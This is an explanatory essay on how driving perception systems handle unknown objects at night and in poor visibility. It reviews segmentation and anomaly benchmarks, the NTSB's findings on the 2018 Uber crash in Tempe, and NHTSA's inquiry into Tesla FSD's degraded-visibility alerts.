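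A planning system also has to know how many objects there are. If a deer is standing next to a cardboard box, a detector could correctly mark both as one connected area, but only the deer might run. The *Leaderboard* page of OoDIS, a newer benchmark, argues that a map of anomalous pixels is not enough for planning or tracking when a scene has several anomalies. The benchmark requires detectors to separate the individual objects.

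### Unknown objects in unfamiliar conditions

An unexpected object such as a mattress is at least as likely to be on the road at night as by day, and darkness and the object's unfamiliarity can each affect how well a detector handles the other. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests new classes and changed conditions together. Its networks learn seven Cityscapes classes, apparently road, pavement, buildings, vegetation, sky, people and cars, and then have to label all 19 classes in ACDC. The networks build on vision-language models, and users supply the names of the new classes.

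One of the methods, CLIPSelf, had an average IoU of 68 percent on the seven classes it was trained on and 28 percent on the other twelve. Some of this gap exists because the twelve are harder to segment. They include poles, fences and traffic lights, which are often thin or small. The SegFormer network trained on all 19 classes in daylight provides a rough measure of this difficulty, since it averaged 72 percent on the same seven classes and 48 percent on the twelve. CLIPSelf was therefore 4 points behind SegFormer on the seven classes and 20 points behind on the twelve, for which it was given only the names.

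This test measures whether a network can label a new class once someone has named it, but not whether a detector would notice an object nobody had named, or whether darkness would make such an object harder to notice.

Darkness could make the whole scene look unfamiliar, so that the detector flags ordinary road as well as the mattress, or it could hide the features that distinguish the mattress, so that the detector misses it. Suppose a threshold chosen by day flags 1 percent of road pixels and 80 percent of mattress pixels. If it flags 20 percent of the road and 95 percent of the mattress at night, false alarms increase. If it instead flags 1 percent of the road and 10 percent of the mattress, the car may drive into the mattress without warning. Detection is worse in both cases, and one could not tell from a lower AP at night which had happened.

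In the tests on familiar scenes, the day-trained networks were less confident in the unreadable parts of Dark Zurich. Detectors that use confidence are therefore likely to raise false alarms, because they would tend to flag those parts whether or not they contained an unknown object.

If a mattress on the road is in a part of the image too dark to read, no detector can be expected to find it. The most a system can do is report that that part of the road isn't visible, so the car can slow down. An alarm about the dark region is correct for this purpose, but an anomaly benchmark would count it as false if the road there was empty.

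To separate these effects, researchers would need images of the same stretch of road with and without the object, both by day and by night. They could then fix the threshold using the daytime images and count missed objects and false alarms separately at night. ACDC's matched routes already provide something close to the day and night images without an object.

### Recordings do not react

Dark Zurich and ACDC contain images of real streets, including the glare, reflections and wet glass that artificial corruptions leave out. But the next image in a recording is the same whatever the network outputs, so these tests leave out the effects of the car's response. A car that slows down after an uncertain prediction has more time and gets a closer view of the object, while one that steers the wrong way encounters a scene that is not in the recording.

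Most benchmarks also score single images, while a car receives a continuous stream. At the 30 images per second that ACDC's camera recorded, a detector that raises a false alarm on one image in a thousand does so about every 33 seconds. A car could respond only after several alarms in a row, which would help if errors were independent. But consecutive images show nearly the same view, so a detector that misses a mattress in one image is likely to miss it in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed an object in half of all images would have about a 0.1 percent chance of missing it ten times in a row.

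ACDC has equal numbers of foggy, dark, rainy and snowy scenes, and the researchers chose those with the most intense conditions and the most complex views. This makes the test demanding, but its results can't be used to estimate how often a car would fail in a year of ordinary driving. Unknown objects appear in a large share of the anomaly benchmarks' images, far more often than drivers encounter them.

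The scores don't account for the consequences of an error. A network that labels a strip of pavement as road gets as many pixels wrong as one that misses a distant pedestrian of the same size in the image. Whether either mistake matters depends on the car's speed, path and other sensors, which a segmentation benchmark does not include. Crash investigations, by contrast, examine vehicles that acted on their software's output.

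## Crash investigations

A driving system that hits a mattress on the road may have failed to detect it. It may instead have detected something but confidently mislabelled it, for example as a shadow. Or it may have registered that the object was unfamiliar, but nothing in the software slowed the car or warned the driver in response. Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty could prevent the second failure but not the third, because the software would still not act on them.

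Investigators in the United States have examined a fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle and a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance.

### Tempe, Arizona

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the last seconds before impact, taken from the vehicle's data.

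The vehicle had radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Its software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The software predicted where each object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and the typical goal of objects with that label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle.

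Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, and a single position contains no information about speed or direction. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 0.7 metres in half a second, which is enough to show that they are crossing the road if the software still has both positions. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

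| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
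| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car therefore detected the pedestrian in good time, but for about four seconds the software predicted no conflict. Each time it gave her a new label, it treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to work out her movement, it relied on the goal assigned to that label and wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane instead of crossing it. The software planned to steer around a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact, but within 0.3 seconds that was no longer possible.

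### A known class in an unforeseen situation

The software had a "pedestrian" class, so the woman did not belong to an unknown class, but it never gave her that label. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it assigned them no explicit goal. It might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

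The software's design did not account for people crossing between junctions, although Uber's operator training covered them. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told NTSB that they occasionally came across such pedestrians. NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

The changing labels are harder to explain. A person walking beside a bicycle has features of two known classes, and such people may have been rare in the training data. If so, this was a distribution shift, and more examples would have reduced the uncertainty. But the NTSB does not describe the training data, so the classifier may have had plenty of examples and still performed badly on noisy measurements.

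The role of darkness is also unclear. Lidar provides its own light, and all but the first label in the timeline came from lidar. Investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights lit the road well enough. But in the camera recordings, the pedestrian became visible only about two seconds before impact, so the cameras may have contributed less than they would have in daylight.

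Much of the research on open-set recognition aims to build classifiers that recognize when an object belongs to none of their known classes. Uber's software had a label for such objects, "other", and applied it 5.2 seconds before impact. The label led to less cautious driving because the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was. With this rule, even a perfect detector of unknown classes would have been dangerous, since the software would also have treated a deer labelled "other" as stationary until the next label.

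This was a failure to act on uncertainty, at least in the loose sense that an unstable label is a warning sign. The timeline has labels but no probabilities, so it is unknown whether the classifier itself was uncertain. It could have given "vehicle" a probability of 0.99 at one moment and "other" 0.99 at the next, or it could have been close to even odds throughout.

### One second without braking

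1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator.

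After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car struck the woman. The operator touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The delay by itself made little difference, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have reached the same spot at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked within Uber's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact. Most of the chance to avoid her had passed in the earlier seconds, when the software predicted her path incorrectly.

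The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research's track test using a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended with no collision or a much slower one.

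Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said the new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians away from crosswalks and no longer suppressed braking.

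If Uber's account is right, the sensors had recorded enough information to identify the pedestrian, so the original mistakes were reducible. But Uber ran the test itself, on a single scene its engineers had studied, after changing many parts of the software at once. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the new version would have handled other unexpected situations.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction, not the software, as the probable cause. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber relied on a person to handle whatever the software could not, but the NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation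 that rarely fails.

### An alarm for the cameras

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, and it also depends on the driver to supervise it and take over. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry (PE24031) into how FSD performs in poor visibility.

FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. This task differs from measuring epistemic uncertainty, because a camera-only system's uncertainty about what is behind a bank of fog is largely aleatoric. But the detection system can also miss a kind of glare or dust that its designers did not cover, and that error may be reducible.

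NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this first stage on 18 March, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

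These findings include all three kinds of failure, though NHTSA does not say how many crashes involved each. Missing the vehicle ahead is a failure to detect. Giving no sign that the view has deteriorated is a failure to register uncertainty, at least about the input. A late alert is harder to classify, because the system may have recognised the fog too late, or recognised it early and delayed the alert. The driver could do little in either case, since a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres in a second, but engineers would need to fix different parts of the software.

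Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA suspects that it has not counted all the crashes, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that kept the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

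NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the first stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency's concern now extends to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The transport news outlet TTNews reports that an engineering analysis could be the basis for seeking a recall.

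On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detail in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including when each kind of obstruction comes into view, when the system recognises it, when it alerts the driver and when it hands over control. With those times, investigators could tell slow recognition from a slow alert. NHTSA also asked for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, for counts of correct and false alarms, and about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change could keep a driver from noticing a correct warning, though NHTSA does not say that it contributed to any crash.

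The letter is mainly about glare, fog and airborne dust. It defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear. According to a footnote, headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. The inquiry is therefore only indirect evidence about night driving.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) that the inquiry was still under way in early October. Since the March upgrade, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi has urged the government to act on drivers who stop paying attention. According to the Turkish news report *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, he cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. A silent yellow alert would not help a sleeping driver, even if it appeared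 in time.

### Crashes without a denominator

Crash records are good evidence of whether a warning reached anyone in time. In the Tempe crash, investigators could determine that the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact and compare that with where the operator was looking.

Investigators can't use the same records to estimate how often an alarm works. Suppose two alarms each encounter fog 10,000 times, and one warns the driver in time 9,900 times and the other only 5,000. If one in a hundred unwarned drivers crashes and no warned driver does, there will be one crash with the better alarm and 50 with the worse one. In all 51 cases, an investigator would find that the driver wasn't warned in time.

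An investigator could use crash counts to distinguish the two alarms only if they also knew how often each car had encountered fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but those totals would not show how many miles were driven in fog. Crash files also leave out false alarms, which produce no report. The counts of correct and false alarms that NHTSA requested could fill some of this gap if the test conditions resembled those on the road.

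Neither investigation's public records contain the networks' epistemic uncertainty or the class probabilities needed to calculate it. In the FSD case, the network's uncertainty may have risen sharply in the fog while the alarm used some other signal, or it may have stayed low until the crash. The findings are equally compatible with both possibilities.

### Closing at 11 p.m.

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they don't handle well. On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). The service started in June 2025 with hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, so it still closes earlier than it did then (Digital Trends,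 *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*).

A grey kitten on grey tarmac is probably not an unknown class, and more training pictures of kittens would help only to the extent that the camera records a difference between the animal and the road. Musk has suggested getting more information from the cameras by having AI analyse the number of photons that reach them. Waymo, a competitor whose robotaxis run around the clock, adds lidar and radar. These sensors reduce the dependence on outside light but do not remove the risk. 凤凰网 notes that a Waymo car killed a cat late one night in 2025.

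An 11 p.m. closing time reduces the number of miles the robotaxis drive in the dark, but they still drive after sunset, and the road is about as dark at 10:30 as at 11:30. Musk did not explain why 11 p.m. should be the limit, as GSMinfo's *Сірі кошенята на асфальті* observes.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to operate. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had excluded heavy rain and snow from its tests but not darkness. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Limits like these do not depend on the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, because people decide in advance where and when the car may drive. They work for conditions that someone has thought of and that a map, a clock or a weather forecast can identify. But a mattress can still fall onto a permitted road during permitted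 hours, and the car needs to detect it and respond.
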